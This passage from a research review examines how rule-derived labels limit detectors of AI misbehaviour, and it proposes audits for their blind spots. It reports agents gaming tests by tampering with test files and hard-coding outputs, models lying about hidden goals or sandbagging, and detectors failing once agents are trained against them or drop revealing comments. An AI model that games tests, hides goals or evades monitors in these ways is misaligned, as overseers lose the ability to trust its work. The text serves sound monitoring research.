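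The rule also missed seven of the 14 confirmed cases of reward hacking. In three of these, the agent cheated but still failed the visible tests, and in the other four, its solution passed every test, including the hidden ones. The rule's true recall could be below 50%, because people only spot-checked the solutions that no method had flagged.

The check for changed test files did worse. On the 145 problems it fired six times, always on Google's agent. Five times the agent had deleted the test file after its correct solution had passed, apparently to tidy up. The sixth was an edit that the reviewers did count as reward hacking, though the solution was correct. A rule that is right 95 times out of 100 in the invented transcript example was right once in six here. (HackTrace points the same way. With editable tests, 98% of the shortcuts involved a changed test file, but the bare fact of a change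 had an AUC of only 0.92, so roughly one honest attempt in seven must have changed the file too.)

Gabor and colleagues warned that studies trying to capture all reward hacking can't use passing the tests as a first filter. They didn't train a detector on these labels, so their results concern only the quality of the rules.

### Training only on cheating that works

In HackTrace, Jiang and colleagues directly tested how such labels affect a detector. They made a second set of labels in which only successful shortcuts, those that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one, were positive and all others were negative. With editable tests, only 294 of the 11,003 shortcuts in the training data had succeeded.

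The table shows AUCs on editable tests. The rereading probe processes the finished files in a separate pass, without the question about truthfulness.

| Detector | Trained on all shortcuts, tested on all | Trained on successes, tested on successes | Trained on successes, tested on all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed readouts | 0.962 | 0.987 | 0.303 |
| MultiMax | 0.981 | 0.968 | 0.650 |
| Self-report probe | 0.990 | 0.882 | 0.149 |
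| Rereading probe | 0.998 | 0.927 | 0.133 |

The detectors trained on successes were good at finding successes. But when tested on all shortcuts, their AUCs ranged from 0.13 to 0.65, compared with 0.96 to 0.998 for detectors trained on attempts. A team that tested only on the kind of label it had trained on would have seen only the good results in the middle column.

The detectors trained on successes may have seen too little test tampering, because almost all the successful shortcuts in the training data came from the read-only tests. To check this, Jiang and colleagues retrained two detectors on editable tests alone, and gave the versions trained on attempts only 294 positives, from the same problems. These versions still had AUCs of 0.94 and 0.99, while the versions trained on successes had 0.44 and 0.18, so the number of positives did not cause the difference.

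Leaving the failed shortcuts out of training, instead of labelling them negative, raised the AUCs to 0.51 and 0.65. The first is no better than guessing, and both are still far below what correct labels achieved. A real project would not have this option, because identifying the attempts to leave out required the judge's labels.

With read-only tests, the choice of label mattered much less. Training on successes instead of attempts lowered the fixed readouts' scores on failed shortcuts from 0.990 to 0.840, and MultiMax's only from 0.997 to 0.992. Requiring success still labeled about 79% of the shortcuts in the read-only training data as positive, compared with under 3% for editable tests. The two versions also differ in the kind of cheating, so the share labeled positive may not explain the whole gap, but the gap is in the direction the theory predicts. In a repeat of the editable-test experiment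 with another model, Llama-3.1-8B, detectors trained on successes scored 0.45 to 0.70 at ranking all shortcuts, again well below those trained on attempts.

### Kinds of cheating left out of training

The shortcuts that the screen missed were in the training data with the wrong label, but a new kind of cheating may not be in the data at all. To study this case, Jiang and colleagues removed one kind of cheating at a time from the positive examples, retrained MultiMax and tested it on the kind they had removed.

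| Kind of shortcut tested | All kinds in training | That kind left out |
|---|---|---|
| Test tampering | 0.968 | 0.764 |
| Hard-coding | 0.996 | 0.992 |
| Special-casing | 1.000 | 0.999 |

The last two rows are weaker evidence of transfer than they appear, because hard-coding and special-casing are similar. Both put expected outputs into the solution, and the difficulty of telling them apart was one of the two main reasons the human annotator and the judge disagreed about a shortcut's category. Leaving out one still left thousands of examples of the other.

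No other kind of cheating in the data closely resembles test tampering. Every case of tampering involves an edit to the test file, compared with fewer than 2% of cases of the other two kinds. The AUC of 0.764 is therefore a better indication of how well the classifier would detect a truly new kind of cheating. It is well above chance, so the kinds must have something in common. One possibility is that the agent tends to describe its shortcuts in comments. In the read-only test set, 93% of the cheating solutions had a comment that described the shortcut. An agent that had learned to leave out such comments might be harder to catch.

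No pooling method was best for every kind of transfer. When the training data included only editable tests, where nearly all cheating is test tampering, MultiMax scored 0.959 on the read-only tests and the attention probe scored 0.671. Adding read-only examples to the training data raised both scores to 0.997.

The order reversed in a new environment, where a different model, Qwen3.5-4B, wrote single functions and could see only one test. The attention probe scored 0.917 and MultiMax 0.634. Cross-validation on the original data had favoured MultiMax, so the team could not have learned from that data which probe would do better in the new environment. The 0.917 may also be too high, because the cheating and honest functions came from differently trained versions of the model, and the probe may have picked up differences between those versions.

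Training an agent against a detector also changes the cases the detector has to recognise. When the team used a word-based detector as a penalty in reinforcement learning, the detector's AUC on the agent's own passing solutions fell from 0.96 to 0.14.

### Transfer between datasets and answer formats

HackTrace covers one family of tasks. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined eleven public datasets on reward hacking and kept their existing labels, which came from people, language models or fixed rules. Only one of the six sources in the main experiments, an arithmetic game called Countdown-Code, has a hand-written rule like those discussed so far. Its rule counts a transcript as cheating exactly when one particular check is missing from the rewritten test file. The results therefore provide evidence about transfer in general, but little about labels made by rules.

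Quan and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, on five of the six sources and tested it on the sixth.

| Source left out of training | Origin of its labels | AUC before training | AUC after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown-Code | file check | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Jozdien | how the examples were made | 0.745 | 0.984 |
| Matonski | language model | 0.977 | 0.982 |
| MALT | people | 0.881 | 0.937 |
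| TRACE | people | 0.716 | 0.742 |
| School of Reward Hacks | language model | 0.869 | 0.729 |

Training helped on five of the six, but it added less than 0.03 on two of those. MALT and TRACE, which contain long records of agents using tools, were also harder for most of the language models that Quan and colleagues tested without training. Four of those models were 11 to 16 points less accurate on these two sources than on the others.

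On School of Reward Hacks, training made the detector worse by 0.14. The tasks in this source openly state a flawed measure, for instance that a letter of recommendation will be scored partly on its number of positive words, and the cheating answers are written to score well on that measure. Only one other source in the experiment contains cheating through style, so leaving School of Reward Hacks out of training removes many of the relevant examples. That may explain the drop, though Quan and colleagues don't identify a cause.

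After training, the detector's mistakes also became more confident, which would be a problem for self-training. The average AUC over the six sources rose from 0.859 to 0.895, but the log loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, more than doubled from 0.55 to 1.37.

Training a detector on one answer format made it almost perfect on that format but no better than chance on the other, where it did worse than before training. In some of the datasets, a model chooses between given answers, and in others it writes free text. A detector trained on multiple-choice cases had an AUC of 0.999 on new multiple-choice cases but 0.492 on free text, where the untrained model had scored 0.783. A detector trained on free text had an AUC of 0.997 on free text but 0.445 on multiple choice, where the untrained model had scored 0.587.

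### From easily checked falsehoods to harder ones

The best evidence of transfer to harder cases comes from work on lying. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on falsehoods that anyone can verify from the transcript, such as a model misreporting what a tool has just returned. They then tested the probes on falsehoods that nobody can verify from the transcript. For example, the same denial of having a hidden goal may be true for one model and false for another.

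As in training on a narrow rule, the training data contain only cases that are easy to label, but the labels didn't come from rules. In about three quarters of the 163,016 training transcripts, the team took an existing conversation whose answer was known to be honest or deceptive, added a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and supplied a true or false reply. The way each example was built determined its label. Language models then filtered out doubtful examples, and the team estimates that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

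Hollinsworth and colleagues ran three tests on the harder falsehoods:

- They asked models multiple-choice questions that each model had answered the same way ten times out of ten, and added a hint that led it to give a different answer. From a model size of 9 billion parameters upwards in the Qwen family, their most flexible probe was close to perfect at telling whether an answer went against the model's earlier belief.
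- They asked models developed in China about politically sensitive topics. The probes had AUCs of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. The test used only answers that another language model had judged clearly truthful or clearly deceptive, which makes it easier than real use.
- They asked eight specially trained models about hidden goals. On five, the AUC was between 0.904 and 0.997. It was 0.81 and 0.83 on two others, and 0.63 on a model trained to do badly at mathematics on purpose.

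The probes also transferred to a very different setting, agents with secret instructions to sabotage a task, where the best AUCs were 0.987 and 0.980 on two collections of such tasks. This does not show transfer to falsehoods that are harder to verify in principle, because the agent had been told about its secret task, so a denial contradicted information in its own instructions.

These results are much better than the 0.764 for unseen test tampering, for several possible reasons. The training data came from 28 groups of examples with varied topics and formats, so a probe could less easily rely on the quirks of any one group. The harder falsehoods were mostly absent from the training data, whereas the HackTrace screen had put emptied test files in its training data with negative labels. The models may also already represent the difference clearly enough that little training is needed. On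 the hidden goals, a simple baseline that compares how likely the model is to admit or deny a lie had a median AUC of 0.913, slightly above the 0.908 of the most flexible probe. Some of the success is therefore due to the model being probed, and the probes might do worse on another model.

The weakest result may have a different cause from the other failures. When Hollinsworth and colleagues added an example of the deliberately bad mathematics to the conversation, the AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. They suggest that without the example, the model may not have believed it had the goal, in which case its denial wasn't a lie. This is plausible, and another method of reading the model's internal states gave it some support. If they are right, better labels wouldn't have helped, because the model's internal states didn't contain the information. But someone who got a low score from the probe on an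 unfamiliar model couldn't tell whether the denial was honest or the probe had missed a lie.

Other studies of lie detection are less encouraging. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) tested probes that were each trained for a particular type of deception. The probe trained for a given type was among the three best at detecting it in only 8 of 16 cases. Several types were easy for many of the probes to detect, which suggests that some of the signal is common to all deception. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) notes that a probe can be nearly perfect on data like its training data and worse than guessing on other data. In earlier work that it reviews, probes had learned to respond to negation or writing style, so they ranked honest text as more deceptive than lies when those features accompanied honesty instead of lying.

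The gap in detection is particularly large between lies that researchers ask for and lies that a model tells unprompted. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a detector had an overall AUC of 0.94 on an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.98 on a 70-billion-parameter one. At the threshold in use, it flagged only 9% of the smaller model's unprompted lies and 2% of the larger one's. Unprompted lies made up only 9% and 4% of the deceptive test responses, respectively, so they hardly affected the overall AUCs. The labels didn't come from rules here either. According to the paper, the missed lies were subtle.

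HackTrace had better results on the same kind of transfer. It tested probes trained on invited shortcuts on the 4,000 attempts under the neutral read-only prompt, where the agent had cheated 37 times without an invitation. At a threshold that flags 1% of honest attempts in the main test set, the probes caught between 70% and 87% of these shortcuts. But hard-coded outputs look much the same whether or not a prompt asks for them, and all 37 shortcuts were of kinds labelled correctly in the training data.

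## Audits for inherited blind spots

A judge revealed the blind spot in HackTrace's screen by reading a sample of the skipped attempts. Research on Twitter bots (automated accounts) had a similar problem for years, although there, how people collected the accounts mattered as much as how they labelled them.

### Twitter bots and the word "earthquake"

*Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (Hays, Schutzman and colleagues, 2023) audits the public datasets that researchers use to train and test bot detectors. Some published detectors are nearly perfect on these datasets. To test how much a detector has to learn to do well on them, the team trained small decision trees that use at most four yes/no questions about an account.

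On cresci-2017, one of the most widely used datasets, checking only whether an account had tweeted the word "earthquake" gave 98% accuracy. The human accounts came from an earlier project on detecting natural disasters through Twitter, so they had all used the word. On twibot-2020, it was enough to check whether Twitter had verified the account. Data collection for that dataset had started from well-known users, and every verified account was automatically labelled human, so the tree had learned one of the labelling rules.

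The table shows six of the datasets. For the last column, the team trained a random forest (many decision trees that vote) on all the other datasets, using basic counts such as followers and tweets. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of bots and the share of humans classified correctly, so guessing gives 50%.

| Dataset | Questions asked, at most | Accuracy of the small tree | Accuracy of the best published detector | Balanced accuracy of a forest trained on the other datasets |
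|---|---|---|---|---|
| cresci-2017 | 1 | 98% | 100% | 84% |
| cresci-2015 | 3 | 98% | 99% | 83% |
| caverlee-2011 | 2 | 91% | 99% | 57% |
| twibot-2020 | 1 | 82% | 87% | 55% |
| gilani-2017 | 3 | 77% | 86% | 52% |
| rtbust-2019 | 4 | 71% | 93% | 53% |

The forests had balanced accuracies of 71% to 83% on new accounts from the datasets they had trained on. They did little better than guessing on six of the ten datasets that were left out of training, one at a time. The two cresci datasets are exceptions because they share accounts with other datasets or come from the same research group.

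The small tree was far behind on rtbust-2019, but that may be another case of the same problem. People had picked out the bots in this dataset by their suspicious retweet timing. The best published detector uses retweet timing, which the small tree had no access to.

Poor transfer could also mean that the datasets contain different types of bot, such as spammers and fake followers. Hays and colleagues therefore compared datasets of the same type. A small decision tree could tell which of seven spam-bot datasets an account came from with 97% accuracy. It could also partly tell apart the human accounts from different datasets, with a balanced accuracy of 43%, against 17% for guessing. This is strong evidence that the detectors learned how each team had found its accounts, but weaker evidence about rules in particular, since people labelled most of these accounts by hand.

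Poor transfer remains a problem in bot detection. *Boosting Bot Detection via Heterophily-Aware Representation Learning and Prototype-Guided Cluster Discovery* (2025) split one dataset into ten communities of accounts and found that supervised detectors transferred poorly between them. *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning* (2026) trains a detector on 15 datasets at once and tries to make it ignore the differences between them.

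### Rules that work for one group of people

A rule can also be accurate for one group of people but not for another. *Mitigating Source Bias for Fairer Weak Supervision* (Shin, Cromp and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank that labels loan applicants by a credit-score threshold. The rule may work well for people born in the country but badly for immigrants, who have had less time to build a credit history.

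In their model, each rule has a centre, the sort of case on which it is most accurate. At distance d from the centre, the chance that the rule is right is

1 / (1 + exp(−2θ / (1 + d))),

where θ is the rule's strength. With θ = 1.5, the rule is right 95% of the time at its centre and 65% of the time at a distance of 4. For a group that is far enough away, it is no better than a coin toss, even if a classifier trained on gold labels would serve both groups equally well.

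As evidence, they show rules for predicting from census data who earns over $50,000. One of these was right 90 to 100% of the time in one group and 60 to 70% in the other. (Some of this gap probably has a simpler cause. About 11% of one group and 30% of the other earn that much, so a rule that always answered "no" would be right 89% and 70% of the time.)

Their correction works on the labels, before any detector is trained:

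1. A program estimates each rule's accuracy in each group from how often the rules agree, without gold labels.
2. If a rule is clearly less accurate in one group, the program matches each case in that group to a similar case in the other. It can take the nearest neighbour directly, or first shift the whole group onto the other one by the cheapest route, a technique called optimal transport.
3. The case takes over the label that the rule gave to its match.
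4. The usual merging of votes and training follow.

The table shows results on three of the six datasets. The recall gap is the difference between the two groups in the share of actual positives that the detector finds.

| Dataset | Labels | Accuracy | F-measure | Recall gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | uncorrected | 67.4% | 0.258 | 0.450 |
| | nearest neighbour | 87.6% | 0.550 | 0.064 |
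| | linear transport | 89.2% | 0.304 | 0.124 |
| Census income | uncorrected | 71.7% | 0.587 | 0.325 |
| | nearest neighbour | 72.0% | 0.592 | 0.273 |
| | linear transport | 56.0% | 0.472 | 0.980 |
| Toxic comments | uncorrected | 85.4% | 0.223 | 0.546 |
| | nearest neighbour | 87.9% | 0.068 | 0.047 |
| | linear transport | 88.0% | 0.070 | 0.039 |

The paper's headline 32% accuracy gain is the relative change from 67.4% to 89.2% on the bank data. Always predicting "no" would be about as accurate, because only about 11% of the bank's customers aged 25 or over took up the offer. The nearest-neighbour result is more convincing, since the F-measure doubled and the recall gap almost closed.

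On the toxic comments, the gap closed mainly because the detector stopped finding much in either group. Linear transport failed badly on the census data, and Shin and colleagues suspect that the way they coded categories as numbers distorted the distances.

The correction needs a group in which the rule works well, so it can't help with a kind of positive that the rule misses in every group. It also requires knowing the groups. For datasets without known groups, the team used a program that looks for clusters of errors, but it had to check the rules' merged vote against labels derived from that same vote. Such a search can find cases where the merged vote is uncertain, but not a kind of case that every rule gets wrong in the same way.

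### Test labels from the same source

If the rules also label the test data, a detector that copies them gets the best possible score. Suppose a perfect detector flags all 500 cheating transcripts and nothing else, but transcripts are labeled as cheating only if the test-file rule fired. Then 95 of its flags count as correct and 405 as false alarms, for a precision of 19%. A copy of the rule would get 100% precision and recall.

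Leaving unlabelled cases out of the test avoids these spurious false alarms, but then the score doesn't cover those cases. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) did this in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, with a probe for detecting when someone requests or provides help with harmful hacking. A language model divided each conversation into passages and answered a fixed set of questions about each one. It labelled a passage harmful or harmless only if every line of questioning led to the same answer. The team left the remaining passages out of both training and evaluation. At a threshold meant to flag at most 5% of benign conversations, the probe detected 93.1% of the harmful test passages.

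That figure leaves out the passages that were hardest to judge. This hardly matters here, because only 99 of the 117,290 requests and replies in the test data had no label. Even if all 99 were harmful and the probe missed every one, its recall would be 92.7%. With the test-file rule, leaving out unlabeled transcripts would exclude 9,900 of 10,000, including 405 of the 500 that contain cheating.

Errors in the labels are a bigger problem for the probe's score, because the same procedure labelled the training and test data. In conversations with some harmful content, the probe flagged 21% of the passages labelled harmless, compared with 0.8% in entirely benign conversations. When Alfano and colleagues looked at these flagged passages, many seemed to be harmful. The score counts those as false alarms, and it counts a harmful passage as a correct answer if both the labelling model and the probe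 missed it.

In a further test with labels from another source, the team replayed 1,282 attacks that a judge from the security company Gray Swan had labelled successful. The probe flagged 1,195 of them (93%). This is reassuring about the kinds of misuse in those attacks, but the probe missed at least one successful attack for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours tested.

### Check 1: label a random sample of unmatched cases

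The most direct check for a blind spot is to read cases on which the rule did not fire:

1. Before training, set aside part of the collection. A detector may have memorised the negative label of a case it trained on.
2. Run the rules on this part and remove every case on which a rule for the target behaviour fired.
3. Draw a random sample of the remaining cases. Have people label it without seeing the detector's scores and note what kind of positive each one is.
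4. Work out the detector's recall on the positives, in total and for each kind.

The sample includes both cases the rule was written to find but missed and kinds of positive it never matches, in the proportions in which they occur. Learning about a new setting, such as agents that book travel, would require a sample from that setting.

In the transcript example, 405 of the 9,900 unmatched transcripts contain cheating, so a sample of 500 should include about 20 of them, around eight with edited tests and 12 with hard-coded answers. Suppose the detector flags all the transcripts with edited tests and none of those with hard-coded answers. The table gives the resulting estimates, with 95% intervals by Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions. It assumes people have already read the 100 flagged transcripts.

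| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unmatched transcripts with cheating | 4.0% | 2.6% to 6.1% |
| Number of cheating transcripts the rule missed | 396 | 258 to 604 |
| The rule's recall | 19% | 14% to 27% |
| Detector's recall on unmatched cheating (8 of 20) | 40% | 22% to 61% |
| Detector's recall on hard-coded answers (0 of 12) | 0% | 0% to 24% |

The sample is enough to show that the rule misses most of the cheating and that the detector is poor at finding hard-coded answers, but not to estimate the detector's recall precisely. It can also miss rare kinds of cheating altogether. If only ten of the 9,900 transcripts contained a third kind, there would be about a 60% chance that the sample included none of them.

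Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, show why recall is so hard to measure. For a large random sample, the variance of the estimate is approximately

recall × (1 − recall) / (N × ε),

where N is the number of cases sampled and ε is the share of positives. The denominator is the number of positives in the sample, so the hundreds of negatives add almost nothing. To estimate a recall of 40% to within five points, one needs about 370 positives. In a large collection with the same frequency of cheating, that means reading about 9,000 unmatched transcripts.

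*The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021), a critique of the market for legal document search, complains that vendors advertise samples with a "margin of error of ±5%", which just means 385 random documents. People often overlook that this margin applies to the frequency of relevant documents, not to recall. A sample of 385 unmatched transcripts would include about 16 with cheating, so the margin on the detector's recall would be about ±24 percentage points.

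Small samples also tend to make recall look too high. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) gives an example in which a search finds 1,000 of 4,000 relevant documents, and the other 3,000 are among 100,000 that it didn't retrieve. If people read 100 retrieved and 100 unretrieved documents, their average estimate of recall is 31%, but true recall is 25%. About one time in 20, they find no relevant documents in the unretrieved sample and conclude that recall is perfect. Webber points out that this bias gives people who evaluate their own systems a reason to keep the sample small. In the cheating example, a sample of 500 transcripts overestimates the rule's recall by only about half a percentage point on average.

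### Sampling by detector score

People can find more positives for the same effort by reading a larger share of the transcripts that the detector scored highly. Suppose the 900 highest-scoring unmatched transcripts include all 155 with edited tests, and the other 9,000 include all 250 with hard-coded answers. People read 250 from each group and find 43 cheating transcripts in the first and seven in the second, for a total of 50 positives instead of 20.

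If the detector flags the top 900, its recall in this sample is 43 / 50, or 86%. This is far too high because the sample contains too many high-scoring transcripts. Weighting each transcript by the number it represents corrects for this. Each transcript from the top group represents 900 / 250 = 3.6 transcripts, and each one from the bottom group represents 9,000 / 250 = 36. The 43 transcripts the detector caught then count as 155 and the 7 it missed count as 252, so the estimated recall is 155 / 407, or 38%, which matches the true value.

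Every transcript must have some chance of selection. If nobody reads the bottom group, no weighting can bring the hard-coded answers back.

How much sampling by score improves the precision of the estimate depends on where the missed positives are. In the example, the standard error falls only from about 10 points to 9, because the estimate now depends on seven hard-coded transcripts, each with a large weight. A simple random sample of 500 would have contained about 13 of them. Sampling by score therefore tends to find fewer examples of a blind spot when the detector gives those examples low scores.

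The gain can be much larger if the scores are informative. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) describes a simulation in which sampling equally from ten score bands and weighting the samples cut the spread of recall estimates from 0.034 to 0.014. The true recall was 95%, so few positives had low scores.

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, divide cases into groups and favour some scores when sampling within each group. They measured error rates rather than recall. On one set of handwritten digits, 100 labels chosen this way gave a mean squared error about one-ninth that of 100 random labels. On a breast cancer dataset, favouring certain scores without the groups was slightly worse than random sampling. An auditor looking for blind spots would be wise to keep a good part of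 the sample random.

### Check 2: withhold a rule and its positives

One can also create a blind spot on purpose:

1. Choose a rule that catches a distinct kind of positive, and check with gold labels which of its matches are real.
2. Remove the rule, and take every case it matched out of the training data, including those that other rules also matched.
3. Retrain the detector on what is left.
4. Measure how well it ranks the withheld positives above ordinary negatives.

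This measures whether the detector can recognise a kind of positive that is absent from its labelled positives. A project that labels all unmatched cases negative should also run a second version, which puts some of the withheld positives back into training with negative labels and tests on the rest. Without the rule that matched them, these positives would have been labelled negative. In HackTrace, a wrong label harmed the detection of some shortcuts more than no label did.

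*LOBO* (Echeverría, De Cristofaro and colleagues, 2018) collected more than 20 classes of Twitter bot, including one that tweeted only quotations from Star Wars novels. A detector trained on a mixture of the classes was over 97% accurate. Detectors trained on all but one class caught, in some cases, less than 1% of the bots in the missing class. Adding a small number of examples from that class sometimes fixed this, so even a few gold-labelled cases from a blind spot may be very valuable.

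*ULF* (Sedova and Roth, 2022) uses a related procedure to correct weak labels. It groups training cases by the exact combination of rules that matched, trains a model without some of the groups, and compares the model's predictions with the labels of the withheld cases. This showed, for example, that the word "my" is not a reliable sign of spam in YouTube comments. In an audit, a mismatch could mean either that the rule is wrong or that the detector missed a new kind of case, so step 1 needs gold labels.

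The check probably underestimates real blind spots, because the withheld kind is one that somebody thought of and managed to write a rule for. Kinds that nobody has thought of may be stranger.

### Check 3: remove the trigger from test cases

Dong and colleagues deleted seed words before training. An auditor can make the same kind of change in the test data and leave the detector as it is:

1. Take true positives that the rule matched, and record the detector's scores.
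2. Delete or replace whatever made the rule fire, and have a person confirm that each case is still positive.
3. Score the edited cases again.
4. As a control, delete the same amount of other text from the original cases and score those too.

If the scores fall much further in step 3 than in step 4, the detector depends on the trigger and will tend to miss instances of the same behaviour that lack it. The check does not show whether the detector can find new kinds of positive, because every test case is of a kind that the rule already matches.

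Sometimes the trigger is the behaviour itself. Deleting the edit to the test file from a transcript could also remove the cheating. A better test case would be a transcript in which a script edits the test file, which the file check misses.

It isn't always obvious what to delete. The small decision trees from the Twitter audit could help, since a tree trained on the weak labels shows which few features are enough to reproduce them. Some of these features, like "earthquake" in that audit, would be hard to guess.

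### Check 4: read the disagreements

The cheapest check compares the detector with the rule it learned from:

1. Choose a threshold and run both on cases kept out of training.
2. Collect the cases that the detector flags and the rule doesn't, and separately those that the rule flags and the detector doesn't.
3. Give gold labels to a random sample of each.

Suppose the detector flags 215 transcripts on which the rule abstained, and reviewers find cheating in 60 of a random sample of 100. The detector has found about 129 cheating transcripts that the rule missed. Suppose also that it does not flag 15 of the 100 transcripts the rule flagged, including all five of the rule's false alarms. It has corrected five labels but missed ten true positives, which the project can recover by keeping the rule running alongside the detector.

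This measures how many instances the detector finds that the rule missed, and at what precision. If the readers record the kind of each positive, it can also show that the detector finds a kind the rule never matches. It can't show that the detector misses a kind, because neither group includes transcripts that both the rule and the detector leave unflagged. In the example, those could include all 250 transcripts with hard-coded answers.
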